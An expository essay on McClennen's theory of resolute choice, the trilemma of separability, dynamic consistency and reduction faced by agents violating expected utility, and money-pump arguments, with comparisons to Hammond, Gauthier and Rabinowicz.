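# McClennen's resolute choice and the trilemma for agents facing money pumps

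## Why an agent that violates expected utility must give up one of three conditions

Resolute choice is a policy for making decisions over time. The agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and keeps to it, even at a later point where it would choose otherwise if that choice stood alone. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea out of a dispute over expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Many people have preferences that violate the theory's axioms. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen asks whether such people do worse by their own standards when they make a series of choices. As Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen held that an axiom binds a rational agent only if violating it makes the agent pursue its own objectives less effectively than it could have.

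### Prospects, plans and the money pump

A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing. Expected utility theory gives every outcome a number, its utility, multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome, and ranks prospects by the sum. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, lists four axioms that entail the theory for prospects with finitely many outcomes. Under completeness, the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent between them. Under transitivity, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity excludes sudden jumps in preference as probabilities shift by small steps. The remaining axiom, independence, is the one that causes most of the trouble here:

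X ≻ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z

X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, and pX + (1 − p)Z is the prospect that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axiom applies to every Z and every p above zero. It is plausible if we think of each prospect as the toss of a biased coin that lands heads with probability p. On tails the agent gets Z whatever it chose, so its choice matters only on heads, where the choice is between X and Y.

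The usual way to show that a set of preferences is harmful is to build a money pump, a series of offers through which an agent, following its own preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a simple example. Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar to switch. Alex starts with C and $100, and accepts offers to trade C and a dollar for B, then B and a dollar for A, then A and a dollar for C. Alex ends with the original computer and $97.

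Decision theorists draw cases like this, which involve several choices, as decision trees. Squares mark the points where the agent chooses, circles mark chance events, and every branch ends in an outcome. A plan is a list of what to do at every choice point the agent might reach.

### The Allais preferences

Alex's preferences are cyclic, and few people would defend them. Preferences that violate independence are easier to sympathise with, and the best-known examples come from the economist Maurice Allais. Let X be $1 million for certain and Y a 10/11 chance of $5 million with a 1/11 chance of nothing. An agent may well prefer X because Y carries a real risk of getting nothing. The same agent may prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, because both are unlikely to pay out, the odds are nearly the same, and the prize is five times larger.

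No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Set the utility of nothing at zero. The preference for X then requires

u($1M) > (10/11) × u($5M)

and multiplying both sides by 0.11 gives

0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M)

which means that the agent should have taken the 11% chance of $1 million. The clash with independence is just as direct. An 11% chance of $1 million is a mixture of X with nothing, in the proportion 11 to 89. A 10% chance of $5 million is a mixture of Y with nothing in the same proportion, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. So the agent prefers X to Y and prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X.

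Allais's own first pair was slightly different, offering a choice between $1 million for sure and a prospect with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Lotito's review *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reports that most subjects take the sure million there and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other pair. This pattern violates independence whatever the agent thinks of X and Y on their own, because the two pairs differ only in what happens in the other 89% of cases. This report uses the version with X and Y from here on because it is easier to follow through a tree.

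### The same choice in two stages

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa restated the puzzle as a series of timed steps, which Lotito retells. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 8.55 the agent says what it will choose if it draws a white ball. At 9.00 it draws. If the ball is orange, the agent gets a fixed prize, which here is nothing. If the ball is white, the agent chooses between X and Y at 9.05.

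At 8.55, the plan to take X if the ball is white gives the agent an 11% chance of $1 million, and the plan to take Y if the ball is white gives it a 10% chance of $5 million. The Allais agent prefers the plan to take Y. Suppose the ball is white. At 9.05 the agent must choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble on $5 million, and if nothing else mattered it would take the $1 million. Its tastes have not changed since 8.55, and it has learned only that the ball is white, which its plan already covered.

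Choosing different fixed prizes does not help in general. An agent with Allais's original pair of preferences that preferred Y to X would have no conflict in this tree, but it would face the same conflict in a tree where an orange ball pays $1 million. There it would plan to take X, to be certain of the million, and then want Y once the ball came up white. Mark Machina, an economist who worked on alternatives to expected utility, used the two trees to show that such an agent cannot avoid the conflict by changing its preference between X and Y.

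### McClennen's conditions

To explain what went wrong at 9.05, we need to distinguish three sets of options at a later choice point n. Planned(n) is the set of options at n that continue some plan the agent found acceptable at the outset. Actual(n) is the set it finds acceptable when it arrives at n. Fresh(n) is the set it would find acceptable if the tree began at n, with no history and no branches that chance or the agent had left behind. The labels are simplified, but the distinctions are McClennen's, as Lotito sets them out, and they let us state the conditions exactly.

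Dynamic consistency requires that Planned(n) = Actual(n) at every choice point n that some acceptable plan can still reach. The agent must later make the choices that its plan prescribed. It may not choose an option at n that belongs to no acceptable plan, and it may not count a plan as acceptable if it will reject the plan's continuation when it reaches n.

Separability is the condition that Actual(n) = Fresh(n). The agent's choice at n depends only on what it can still reach from n. Drawing one of the 89 orange balls at 9.00 would have ended the decision problem, but none was drawn, so an agent that satisfies separability treats them as irrelevant at 9.05.

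Reduction requires the agent, at the start of the tree, to rank plans as it would rank their prospects in a single, final choice. Only a plan's possible outcomes and their probabilities matter. McClennen calls this plan reduction and splits it into two conditions. *Simple reduction* covers only trees in which the agent makes a single choice at the beginning and chance determines the rest. In these trees, a plan is acceptable exactly when its prospect is. *Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence* connects these trees to all the others. The extensive form of a problem is the tree as it stands, with its choices at different times. In the normal form, the agent picks a whole plan at the outset and a mechanism carries it out. Coincidence requires that a plan be acceptable in one form exactly when it is acceptable in the other.

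Strictly, then, there are four formal conditions. Grouping the two halves of reduction gives three, which is fine as long as it stays clear which half an agent is rejecting. Anyone who already thinks that only outcomes and probabilities matter will find simple reduction hard to reject. The coincidence condition is a stronger assumption, since real agents seldom have a machine to carry out their plans.

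### From the conditions to independence

Suppose an agent satisfies all the conditions and prefers X to Y. For any third prospect Z and any probability p above zero, we can build a decision tree in which chance yields Z with probability 1 − p and otherwise brings the agent to a choice between X and Y.

1. If the tree began at the choice between X and Y, the agent would take X. This is simple reduction applied to a one-step problem.
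2. By separability, the agent also takes X when it reaches that choice inside the larger tree.
3. By dynamic consistency, the plan to take Y cannot be acceptable at the outset, because the agent would reject its continuation. Some plan must be acceptable, so the agent plans to take X.
4. By the coincidence of normal and extensive form, the agent would also pick the plan to take X if it had to settle everything in advance.
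5. By simple reduction, that choice amounts to preferring the prospect of the plan to take X, which is pX + (1 − p)Z, to the prospect of the plan to take Y, which is pY + (1 − p)Z.

An agent that prefers X to Y therefore also prefers the mixture with X to the mixture with Y, which is one direction of independence. The other direction follows from the two remaining cases. By the same argument, an agent that prefers Y to X prefers the mixture with Y. An agent indifferent between X and Y finds both options acceptable at the choice point, so it finds both plans acceptable, and hence both mixtures. So an agent that prefers the mixture with X must prefer X to Y.

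The Allais agent prefers X to Y, but when Z is nothing and p is 0.11, it also prefers the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. It therefore accepts the argument's starting point and rejects its conclusion. Since the argument gets from one to the other using only separability, dynamic consistency and reduction, the agent must violate at least one of them.

"Trilemma" is a later label for this predicament. In the chapter *Conclusions* (1990), McClennen says that the three conditions together entail the principles behind expected utility, but that someone who finds certain violations of those principles plausible may conclude that the conditions are not all acceptable. The derivation doesn't determine whether to accept the principles or reject a condition. It does show that the Allais agent must give up at least one condition. A myopic chooser gives up dynamic consistency,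 a sophisticated chooser gives up reduction, and a resolute chooser gives up separability.

Authors draw the boundaries between the conditions differently, so they can seem to disagree when they do not. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, calls an agent dynamically consistent if it behaves the same way in a tree as in a static version where it makes all its decisions before any chance event. This definition includes much of what McClennen assigns to the coincidence of normal and extensive form. The same behaviour by a sophisticated chooser therefore violates dynamic consistency under Etchart-Vincent's definition and reduction under McClennen's.

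Other reasons to doubt reduction have nothing to do with changing one's mind. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, considers people who prefer to learn the result of a gamble late so that they can stay hopeful for longer. Two trees can give them the same probabilities of the same prizes and differ only in when the news arrives. Someone who cares about the difference violates a reduction condition but is not obviously making a mistake. Faria concludes that giving up the condition makes sense in some contexts.

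### What it takes to get an ordering

Expected utility requires more than independence. The agent must also rank all prospects in a single order. McClennen points out in *Introduction and sketch of the main argument* (1990) that theorists usually assume, without saying so, that this order is context free, meaning that it does not depend on which other options are available.

In trees without chance events, the same three conditions also rule out choosing between two options differently when a third is available. Suppose an agent takes X when it can have only X or Y, but takes Y when W is also available. It first decides whether to take W or move on to a choice between X and Y. By reduction, the only acceptable plan is to move on and take Y, since the agent picks Y from the full menu. But separability requires it to take X once it reaches the second choice, so it departs from its plan and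 violates dynamic consistency.

Getting from here to a complete and transitive ordering takes two background assumptions. The agent must find at least one option acceptable on every finite menu, and the conditions must hold in trees of every shape. The conditions then imply that if some of the options acceptable on a large menu also appear on a smaller menu drawn from it, they are exactly the options acceptable on the smaller one. X counts as at least as good as Y whenever X is acceptable on the menu containing just X and Y. This relation is complete because at least one option in every pair is acceptable.

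To prove transitivity, suppose X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as W. At least one option must be acceptable when all three are available. If W is acceptable, applying the rule to Y and W makes Y acceptable too. If Y is acceptable, applying the rule to X and Y makes X acceptable too. So X must be acceptable when all three are available, and applying the rule again makes it acceptable when only X and W are.

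An agent with incomplete preferences may find two options acceptable without regarding them as equally good. Such an agent violates expected utility, so like the Allais agent, it must give up one of the three conditions.

### Hammond's argument for expected utility

McClennen built on the work of the economist Peter Hammond, who in 1988 published a theorem defending expected utility from nearly the same assumptions. McClennen's *Rationality conditions on dynamic choice* (1990) presents the conditions as one way to divide Hammond's central principle into parts. Hammond's *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992) restates the theorem with three axioms. A theory of choice must prescribe something in every finite decision tree. It must be consistent in subtrees, meaning that it prescribes the same thing at a choice point whether one looks at the whole tree or only at the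 part that begins there. And it must be consequentialist, so two trees offering the same set of prospects must lead to the same chosen prospects, however the trees are arranged.

Independence then follows quickly. In the tree with X, Y and Z, suppose the theory prescribes X in the subtree where only X and Y remain. By consistency, it also prescribes X at that point in the whole tree, so the agent chooses the mixture with X. By consequentialism, the agent must choose the same mixture in any other tree that offers the two mixtures, including one where the agent simply picks between them.

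Hammond's and McClennen's terms are easy to confuse. Hammond's consistency in subtrees plays the same role as McClennen's separability, and Hammond's consequentialism covers most of what McClennen includes under reduction. Machina and others later used "consequentialism" to mean separability, and much of the literature follows them.

Hammond's axioms do not imply expected utility either. They imply a complete, transitive ordering that satisfies independence, and Hammond is explicit that they imply nothing more. Suppose an agent always prefers the prospect with the higher chance of the best outcome, and considers the chance of the second-best outcome only to break ties. It satisfies all three axioms, yet no utility function represents its preferences. Ruling it out requires a further axiom, continuity. The trilemma therefore does not apply to an agent that departs from expected utility only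 by violating continuity.

McClennen and Hammond disagree about what the theorem is for. Hammond regards consistency in subtrees as almost a tautology. In his view, once the agent has reached a choice point, the subtree is the only decision problem it has, and an earlier recommendation that differs from the present one "really carries no force". The one exception is when the agent remembers a past resolution and honouring it matters, in which case Hammond would count honouring or breaking the resolution as part of the outcomes. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, reaches the same ordering and independence conclusions from the idea that a rational agent avoids choosing outcomes it could have foreseen regretting.

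The exception can cover even the Allais preferences. If "nothing, after turning down a sure million" is a different outcome from plain "nothing", these preferences no longer violate independence, because the mixtures no longer share the outcomes the argument requires. Hammond accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology once everything relevant counts as a consequence, and would rather argue about what should count. Faria objects to using redescription as a general answer to Allais because certainty is a feature of a prospect as a whole, and writing it into each separate outcome hides what the agent cares about. An agent that accepts the plain description of the outcomes and keeps its preferences still has to decide which of the three conditions to drop.

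## Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers, and McClennen's case for the resolute one

An example Hammond used in 1976, retold in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007), shows how myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers differ. A man would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and stop before it harms him. Failing that, he would rather never start than become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to carry on. A myopic chooser starts, meaning to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and never starts. A resolute chooser starts, and stops when he planned to.

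The drug changes the man's tastes. The economist Robert Strotz, whose 1950s article McClennen discusses in the chapter *Connections* (1990), separated myopic from sophisticated choice while studying people who give too much weight to consumption in the near future. The Allais agent's tastes stay the same throughout, and it doesn't overweight the near future. Its trouble comes entirely from how it ranks risks.

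### The Allais tree with money at stake

At 8.55 the Allais agent prefers the plan to take Y, which gives a 10% chance of $5 million, to the plan to take X, which gives an 11% chance of $1 million. But at 9.05 X is a certain $1 million, and the agent would take it if that choice stood alone. The fees below are illustrative, and their exact size does not matter as long as they are too small to reverse these preferences.

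Suppose the agent starts with a ticket that yields X if the ball is white. At 8.55 a trader offers to exchange it for one that yields Y instead, for $1,000. If the ball is white, the trader will offer at 9.05 to change the ticket back for another $1,000. The myopic agent pays the first fee because it plans to keep the Y ticket and thinks a 10% chance of $5 million is well worth the price. If the ball is white, the agent reconsiders its options and pays again to get X back, so it finishes with $1 million minus $2,000 in fees. If the ball is orange, it loses $1,000. Whichever colour is drawn, it ends up with less than if it had refused both offers.

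Authors use "myopic" in slightly different ways. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson reserves it for an agent that treats each choice as the only one it will ever make. He calls an agent "naive" if it makes a plan without considering whether it will follow that plan, and the trader can exploit both kinds of agent.

The sophisticated agent foresees that it would change the ticket back, so it declines this trader's first exchange and keeps its 11% chance of $1 million. But it would lose money on a different offer. Suppose there are no tickets, and the agent may choose between X and Y at 9.05 if the ball is white. At 8.55 someone offers to bind it to Y for a fee of $10,000. The agent expects that if it declines, it will take X at 9.05, which leaves it with an 11% chance of $1 million. It prefers a 10% chance of $5 million even after the fee, so it pays. But it could have declined the offer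 and then taken Y, which would have left it $10,000 better off whichever ball it drew and whether or not Y paid out. Gustafsson calls a decision tree with this structure the Independence Money Pump, and uses it against anyone whose preferences violate independence in the way the Allais preferences do.

The sophisticated agent satisfies dynamic consistency, since it plans only what it expects to do, and it satisfies separability at 9.05. But it gives up the coincidence of normal and extensive form. The agent would pick the free plan to take Y if a machine were going to carry it out, but in the actual tree it rules that plan out because it does not trust itself to follow it.

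The resolute agent declines the $10,000 offer and takes Y at 9.05. It pays the ticket trader the first $1,000, which buys a prospect it prefers and could not otherwise have had, but it refuses to pay the second.

| Chooser | Two exchanges at $1,000 each | Binding offer at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Makes both: an 11% chance of $1 million, less $1,000 or $2,000 | Declines, then takes X: an 11% chance of $1 million |
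| Sophisticated | Makes neither: an 11% chance of $1 million | Accepts: a 10% chance of $5 million, less $10,000 |
| Resolute | Makes the first only: a 10% chance of $5 million, less $1,000 | Declines, then takes Y: a 10% chance of $5 million |

One plan dominates another if it leaves the agent better off however the chance events turn out. The myopic agent follows a dominated plan when it faces the trader, and the sophisticated agent follows one when it faces the binding offer. The resolute agent avoids dominated plans in both cases.

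A sophisticated agent can make the same kind of mistake when nobody is selling it a commitment. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red, where they know the odds, than on black or yellow. In a version with small sums filled in, the agent first chooses to go up or down. If it goes up, it tosses a coin. On heads, it chooses between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if the ball is black, with a $2 bonus for choosing black. On tails, it has the same choice with yellow in place of black. If it goes down, it gets $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.

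The sophisticated agent knows that if it went up, it would bet on red whichever way the coin landed, which would give it a one-in-three chance of $100. It goes down instead, because that gives it the same chance plus an extra dollar, since the coin evens out the unknown proportion of black to yellow. But it could have gone up and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. It would then have won the $100 in exactly the same cases as by going down, with a bonus of $2 instead of $1.

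### McClennen's pragmatic argument

McClennen accepts that falling for a money pump counts against a method of choice, but denies that obeying the axioms of expected utility is the only remedy. In the chapter *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective* (1990), McClennen concedes that a myopic agent whose preferences violate independence or the ordering principle can typically, and perhaps always, be led into a dominated plan. But the violation need not have this result, because the agent can instead approach the decision tree as a sophisticated or resolute chooser. The remaining question is which of these two approaches is better.

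McClennen's answer rests on trees like the one with the binding offer. The next chapter, *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), describes an entrepreneur who sells a service to sophisticated agents for a modest fee. The agent accepts "even though he could do better, regardless of the turn of events". Without the entrepreneur, the sophisticated agent has to give up the plan it likes best and settle for an 11% chance of $1 million. The resolute agent follows that plan in both situations without paying a fee. If doing worse by one's own standards is a reason to reject a principle of choice, it is a reason to reject separability, which stops the sophisticated agent from doing the same.

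McClennen also thinks that separability leaves no room for planning as people ordinarily understand it. Under separability, a decision made at 8.55 has no force at 9.05 unless the agent would make it again from scratch. In a passage that the philosopher Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen concludes that under separability "the notion of a commitment to a plan has no meaning".

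According to Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wanted a plan the agent could defend both at 8.55, when it plans, and at 9.05, when it acts. A defence of resolute choice that appealed only to the agent's view at 8.55 would be weak, since the agent must still act at 9.05. Coordinating one's choices saves scarce resources, which the agent values as much when it acts as when it plans. In the Allais tree the resource is the $10,000. At 8.55 the agent would rather have Y free than pay for it, and at 9.05 it still prefers Y to Y less $10,000, which is what it would have if it had been sophisticated.

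This defence works better in some trees than in others. When the binding offer is available, resolute choice leaves the agent better off than sophisticated choice from both points of view. Without that offer, the sophisticated agent ends up with X after a white ball, which the Allais agent would prefer at 9.05 if the choice stood alone. The free plan is then better only as seen from 8.55. Even when the offer is available, an agent that declines it can still take X at 9.05, and most of McClennen's critics question whether it would be rational to pass X up at that point.

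### Cooperation among a person's successive selves

McClennen presents the case as a problem of cooperation, and in a sentence quoted by Jaffray he says that resolute choice depends on "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". The selves are a way of speaking about one agent at different times. Call the agent at 8.55 the planner and the agent at 9.05 the actor. The planner can trust the actor or pay $10,000 to bind it. If trusted, the actor can keep to the plan or take X. Both would rather the planner trust the actor and the actor keep to the plan than have the planner pay for the binding. The actor would most like to be trusted and then take X, but a planner that expects this will pay.

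Two people in a prisoner's dilemma are in much the same position. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can be rational to be disposed to cooperate in such cases, because people who can recognise one another's dispositions will exclude known defectors from arrangements that would have benefited them. McClennen connected this argument with resolute choice in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988). A defector would gain most if the other side trusted them anyway, but they can't expect trust from someone who knows they are disposed to defect. The later paper *Rethinking rational cooperation* describes McClennen's 1990 book as a case for the ability to coordinate with one's future selves, and extends the reasoning to rules that several people share.

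Jaffray adds that game theory prescribes sophisticated choice for selves that do not cooperate, since each does the best it can given what the later ones will do. The selves of one person have advantages over strangers because they share many interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

McClennen also allows the selves that have to carry out a plan to compromise, instead of the earliest self dictating it. Jaffray works out how much each self must concede. The smallest concession is to avoid any choice that belongs only to dominated plans. This stops money pumps but doesn't rule out every dominated plan, because choices that each belong to some undominated plan may together form a dominated one.

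An obvious objection is that an agent cannot make itself resolute by deciding to be. If it prefers X at 9.05, it will take X, whatever it resolved at 8.55. McClennen replies that adopting a plan can change what the agent prefers when it comes to act. As Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight*, the resolute agent of the 1990 book comes to judge the planned option better because it has committed itself to it. It would still prefer X to Y if the tree began at 9.05, but the tree began at 8.55, and it now prefers to take Y. In the 1988 paper McClennen says that a rational agent never acts against the preferences it has for actions at the time of choice, so on his view a resolute agent does not have to force itself to do something it would rather not do.

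The reply is consistent, and it shows that the complaint presupposes separability by assuming that the agent's preference at 9.05 must be the one it would have had without a plan. But it does not explain how the preference comes to change. Rabinowicz reports that McClennen later considered two other accounts. On one, the plan makes departing from it unfeasible, and on the other, the agent has a further preference for being steadfast. In 1997 McClennen thought that the right account would probably combine these ideas, but admitted he had not found a fully satisfactory one. McClennen counts weakness of will as a "sign of imperfect rationality" (quoted in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*), so the fact that people break their resolutions does not show that a fully rational agent would too.

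Someone might object instead that an agent who can adopt a plan and be sure of following it has an extra option at the start, so its decision tree is no longer the original one. Rabinowicz rejects this, arguing that a resolute agent, unlike a robot, has to decide again at each point and could depart from the plan at any of them. Rabinowicz does regard resoluteness as a capacity that people have in varying degrees and that tends to be stronger over short periods. The Allais tree lasts only ten minutes, so following a plan through it requires little resoluteness.

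### Does foresight already stop money pumps?

McClennen also claims in his book that money pumps work only against myopic agents, because an agent with foresight can see where the trades lead. Rabinowicz agreed in 1995. Both had in mind pumps like the one that caught Alex, who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent with the same cycle might start with A and be offered the chance to trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A⁻. Here A⁻ is a souring of A, namely A minus a small payment, and the agent still prefers A⁻ to B and prefers C to A⁻. If it refuses an offer, the trading stops.

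A sophisticated agent reasons backward from the last trade. If it held B, it would trade it for A⁻. Trading C for B would therefore leave it with A⁻, and it prefers to keep C. Since it also prefers C to A, it trades A for C and then stops, having paid nothing.

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works even against an agent with foresight. A trader makes three offers in all and repeats any that the agent refuses, so refusing no longer ends the trading. It only leaves the agent one step behind in the cycle when the offers run out. Because the agent always prefers to be one step ahead, it accepts all three offers and ends with A⁻. The pump's weak point is that, to reason backwards through it, the agent must trust itself to choose rationally even at points it could reach only by having already chosen irrationally.

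Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove this weakness by changing the order of the offers. In their upfront money pump, the agent again starts with A:

1. It may exchange A for A⁻, which ends the matter.
2. If it refuses, it may exchange A for B, which also ends the matter.
3. If it refuses again, it may exchange A for C or keep A.

At the last choice the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A. One step earlier, keeping A would therefore lead to C, so the agent would take B, which it prefers to C. At the start, refusing A⁻ would therefore lead to B, so the agent takes A⁻, which it prefers to B. It has paid for A although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

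This argument does not require the agent to trust itself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose that refusing A⁻ were rational. The agent would then still be rational, and would still trust itself, when offered B. If refusing B were also rational, the agent could count on taking C afterwards. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B would be a mistake and it would have to take B. Since it prefers A⁻ to B, refusing A⁻ would then have been a mistake too, contrary to the supposition.

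The loss can be large. Suppose the agent will always pay one more cent to move a step up the cycle, however much it has already paid. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz lengthen the series so that each offer costs one cent more than the next, and the first offer is A for just over $1 million. By the same reasoning, the agent accepts the first offer.

So McClennen was wrong to think that foresight protects every agent with cyclic preferences. If anything, the mistake helps his larger argument, since it means that sophisticated choice exposes an agent to losses even in a tree without chance events. The resolute agent avoids a loss by considering all four outcomes at the start and picking one worth having. It will not pick A⁻, because it can have A. If it settles on A, it refuses all three offers, including the last, even though it would take C if it considered that choice in isolation. If it settles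 on B, it refuses A⁻ and takes B when offered.

A resolute agent with cyclic preferences over A, B and C needs a rule for choosing among them. It cannot just choose the option to which it prefers nothing, because it prefers one of the others to each of them. One rule that Gustafsson discusses in *Money-Pump Arguments* excludes an option only if the agent prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything that option is preferred to. This rule excludes A⁻, because the agent prefers A to it and to everything it is preferred to, but permits A, B and C. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can find something worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if it cannot. In a vicious cycle, a resolute agent has no basis for adopting a plan in the first place. McClennen avoids this problem by requiring that a rational method of evaluation always leave the agent with at least one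 acceptable option, so resolute choice defeats the pump only for agents that meet this requirement.

### How people choose

In a working paper that became a journal article in 2009, Hey and Lotito tested experimentally which type of chooser people resemble. They gave 50 students at the University of York 12 decision trees, and recorded each student's choices and bids in an auction for the right to play each tree. The bids helped to reveal whether students foresaw their later choices. Allowing for random error, the naive model (their term for myopic choice) best fitted 25 students, the resolute model 20 and the sophisticated model 5. The three types choose alike if they satisfy expected utility theory, so the 28 students whose answers clearly departed from the theory are more informative. Of these, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated. Hey and Lotito had not expected so many resolute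 students, and suspect that the 15 minutes they made everyone spend on each set of four trees gave the students time to work out a plan. The results are some evidence that people can be resolute over short periods, but evidence about behaviour cannot settle whether being resolute is rational.

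## Is it rational to keep to a plan one would now rather drop?

At 9.05 the resolute Allais agent takes Y, a 10/11 chance of $5 million, although it would take a certain $1 million if the choice stood alone. The agent may still prefer the million and take Y anyway, in which case it seems to be making a mistake. Or adopting the plan at 8.55 may have changed its preference, so that it now wants Y. McClennen describes it the second way in his 1990 book, but was never quite satisfied with that description. If it is right, he may have only described an agent that drops the Allais preferences when it has to choose, rather than defended those preferences.

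### Gauthier on reasons and courses of action

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) asks what gives an agent a reason to act, and adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and is indifferent to the neighbour. Once the first harvest is in, returning the help would mean work with no benefit to the first farmer. The neighbour can see this and refuses to help, so each harvests alone.

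The neighbour would help in return for a sincere assurance, but the first farmer is a poor liar and cannot sincerely promise to do something while expecting to have sufficient reason not to do it. Gauthier concludes that the farmer is mistaken about what counts as a reason. A rational agent should compare the whole courses of action it can choose, and it has sufficient reason to take a step if that step belongs to the best of them. Getting the help and then leaving for Florida would be better still, but the farmer cannot choose that whole course, because giving a sincere assurance includes intending to honour it.

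Someone might object that the farmer is already doing as well as a rational person can, and that it doesn't matter if other people might do better because they lie well or care about their neighbours. Gauthier answers that being rational, unlike lacking a talent, does not limit what a person can do. A rational person could return the help, and would do so given sufficient reason. If acting on one's reasons predictably makes one's life go worse, the account of reasons is probably wrong.

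Gauthier holds that it is rational to follow through on a plan as long as doing so leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. A farmer whose neighbour helped with the harvest passes this test by returning the help, because the farmer is still better off than if both had harvested alone. Carrying out a threat that was ignored usually fails the test, because the retaliation also harms the person who made the threat, leaving them worse off than if they had never made it.

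In the Allais tree, whether the plan passes the test depends on whether someone offers to bind the agent to Y for $10,000. With the offer, an agent without a plan pays, and after a white ball it has Y less the fee. Keeping to the plan gives it Y without the fee, so the plan passes. Without the offer, an agent with no plan would have X after a white ball, and it prefers X to Y when it considers them alone, so the plan fails. If we instead compared each option with the 11% chance of $1 million that the agent would have faced at 8.55 without the plan, both would pass, because by 9.05 the white ball has made both far better than that chance.

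Gauthier and McClennen disagree about what the plan changes. McClennen's agent comes to prefer the planned option. The interests of Gauthier's farmer stay the same, and returning the help is still a burden, but the farmer has a reason to return it that outweighs the reason to leave. Gauthier therefore avoids having to explain how a plan could alter a preference, but must still show why the reason that favours the whole course of action should outweigh the reason to leave at the last step.

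*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the comparison behind the test because, once the agent would rather drop the plan, the alternative to following it is dropping it now, which the agent prefers, and no longer a life in which the agent never adopted it. Gauthier can reply that an agent who reasons like this would have foreseen dropping the plan and so could not have sincerely adopted it. This explains well why such an agent misses out on the neighbour's help. Whether it shows a mistake in the final step is less clear, since an agent could accept that it would have been better off with a different view of reasons and still think its own view correct. Gauthier also concedes that, because people deliberate at different times, no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will always make one's life go as well as possible.

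In later essays, according to Hurley's review of *Rational Deliberation*, a 2022 collection of Gauthier's papers, Gauthier rejected the idea that each action must be the best response to what others do. He held instead that people who interact rationally should reach an outcome that can't be improved for some of them without making others worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means cooperating. If the same standard applied to the planner at 8.55 and the actor at 9.05, paying $10,000 for the binding would be irrational, because both prefer the free plan.

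### Wise choice

Sophisticated and resolute choice look incompatible because sophisticated choice requires the agent to predict its later choices, while resolute choice seems to let the agent decide them in advance. Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, traces the conflict to two assumptions. Sophisticated choosers assume separability, so they predict their later choices as if no plan could affect them. Resolute choosers assume that normal and extensive form coincide, a condition from McClennen's list that Rabinowicz calls reduction to normal form. They treat every plan that a machine could carry out for them as one they can carry out themselves, so they don't need to predict their later choices.

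Rabinowicz's wise chooser makes neither assumption. As Rabinowicz later described it, the agent asks of each possible plan whether it would carry the plan out after adopting it, allowing for any effect that adopting the plan would have on its later preferences. It rules out the plans it would not carry out, then adopts one that leads to the best of the remaining prospects.

Suppose one Allais agent knows that its resolutions reliably last ten minutes. It counts the plan to take Y as feasible, so it declines the offer to bind itself for $10,000. Another agent knows that it would give in at the sight of a certain million, so it rules the plan out and pays the $10,000. Both choose wisely. The first violates separability and the second violates the coincidence condition, but both satisfy dynamic consistency because they adopt only plans they will follow.

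Wise choice keeps McClennen's claim that a plan can change how an agent later evaluates its options, but drops the claim that a rational agent must be resolute. Rabinowicz considers self-control over time desirable but not rationally required, because whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values when it makes the decision. He compares the agent to a married couple with shared assets. Suppose they own x. The wife prefers y to x, so she pays a trader to exchange x for y. The husband prefers z to y, so he pays to exchange y for z. The wife prefers x to z, so she pays to get x back. The couple loses money although neither spouse has cyclic preferences or makes an irrational trade.

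The comparison is less favourable to the Allais agent. The spouses want different things, but the agent has the same tastes and the same views about the odds at 8.55 and 9.05. It therefore has more reason to expect that it could coordinate with itself than the spouses have to expect that they could coordinate with each other.

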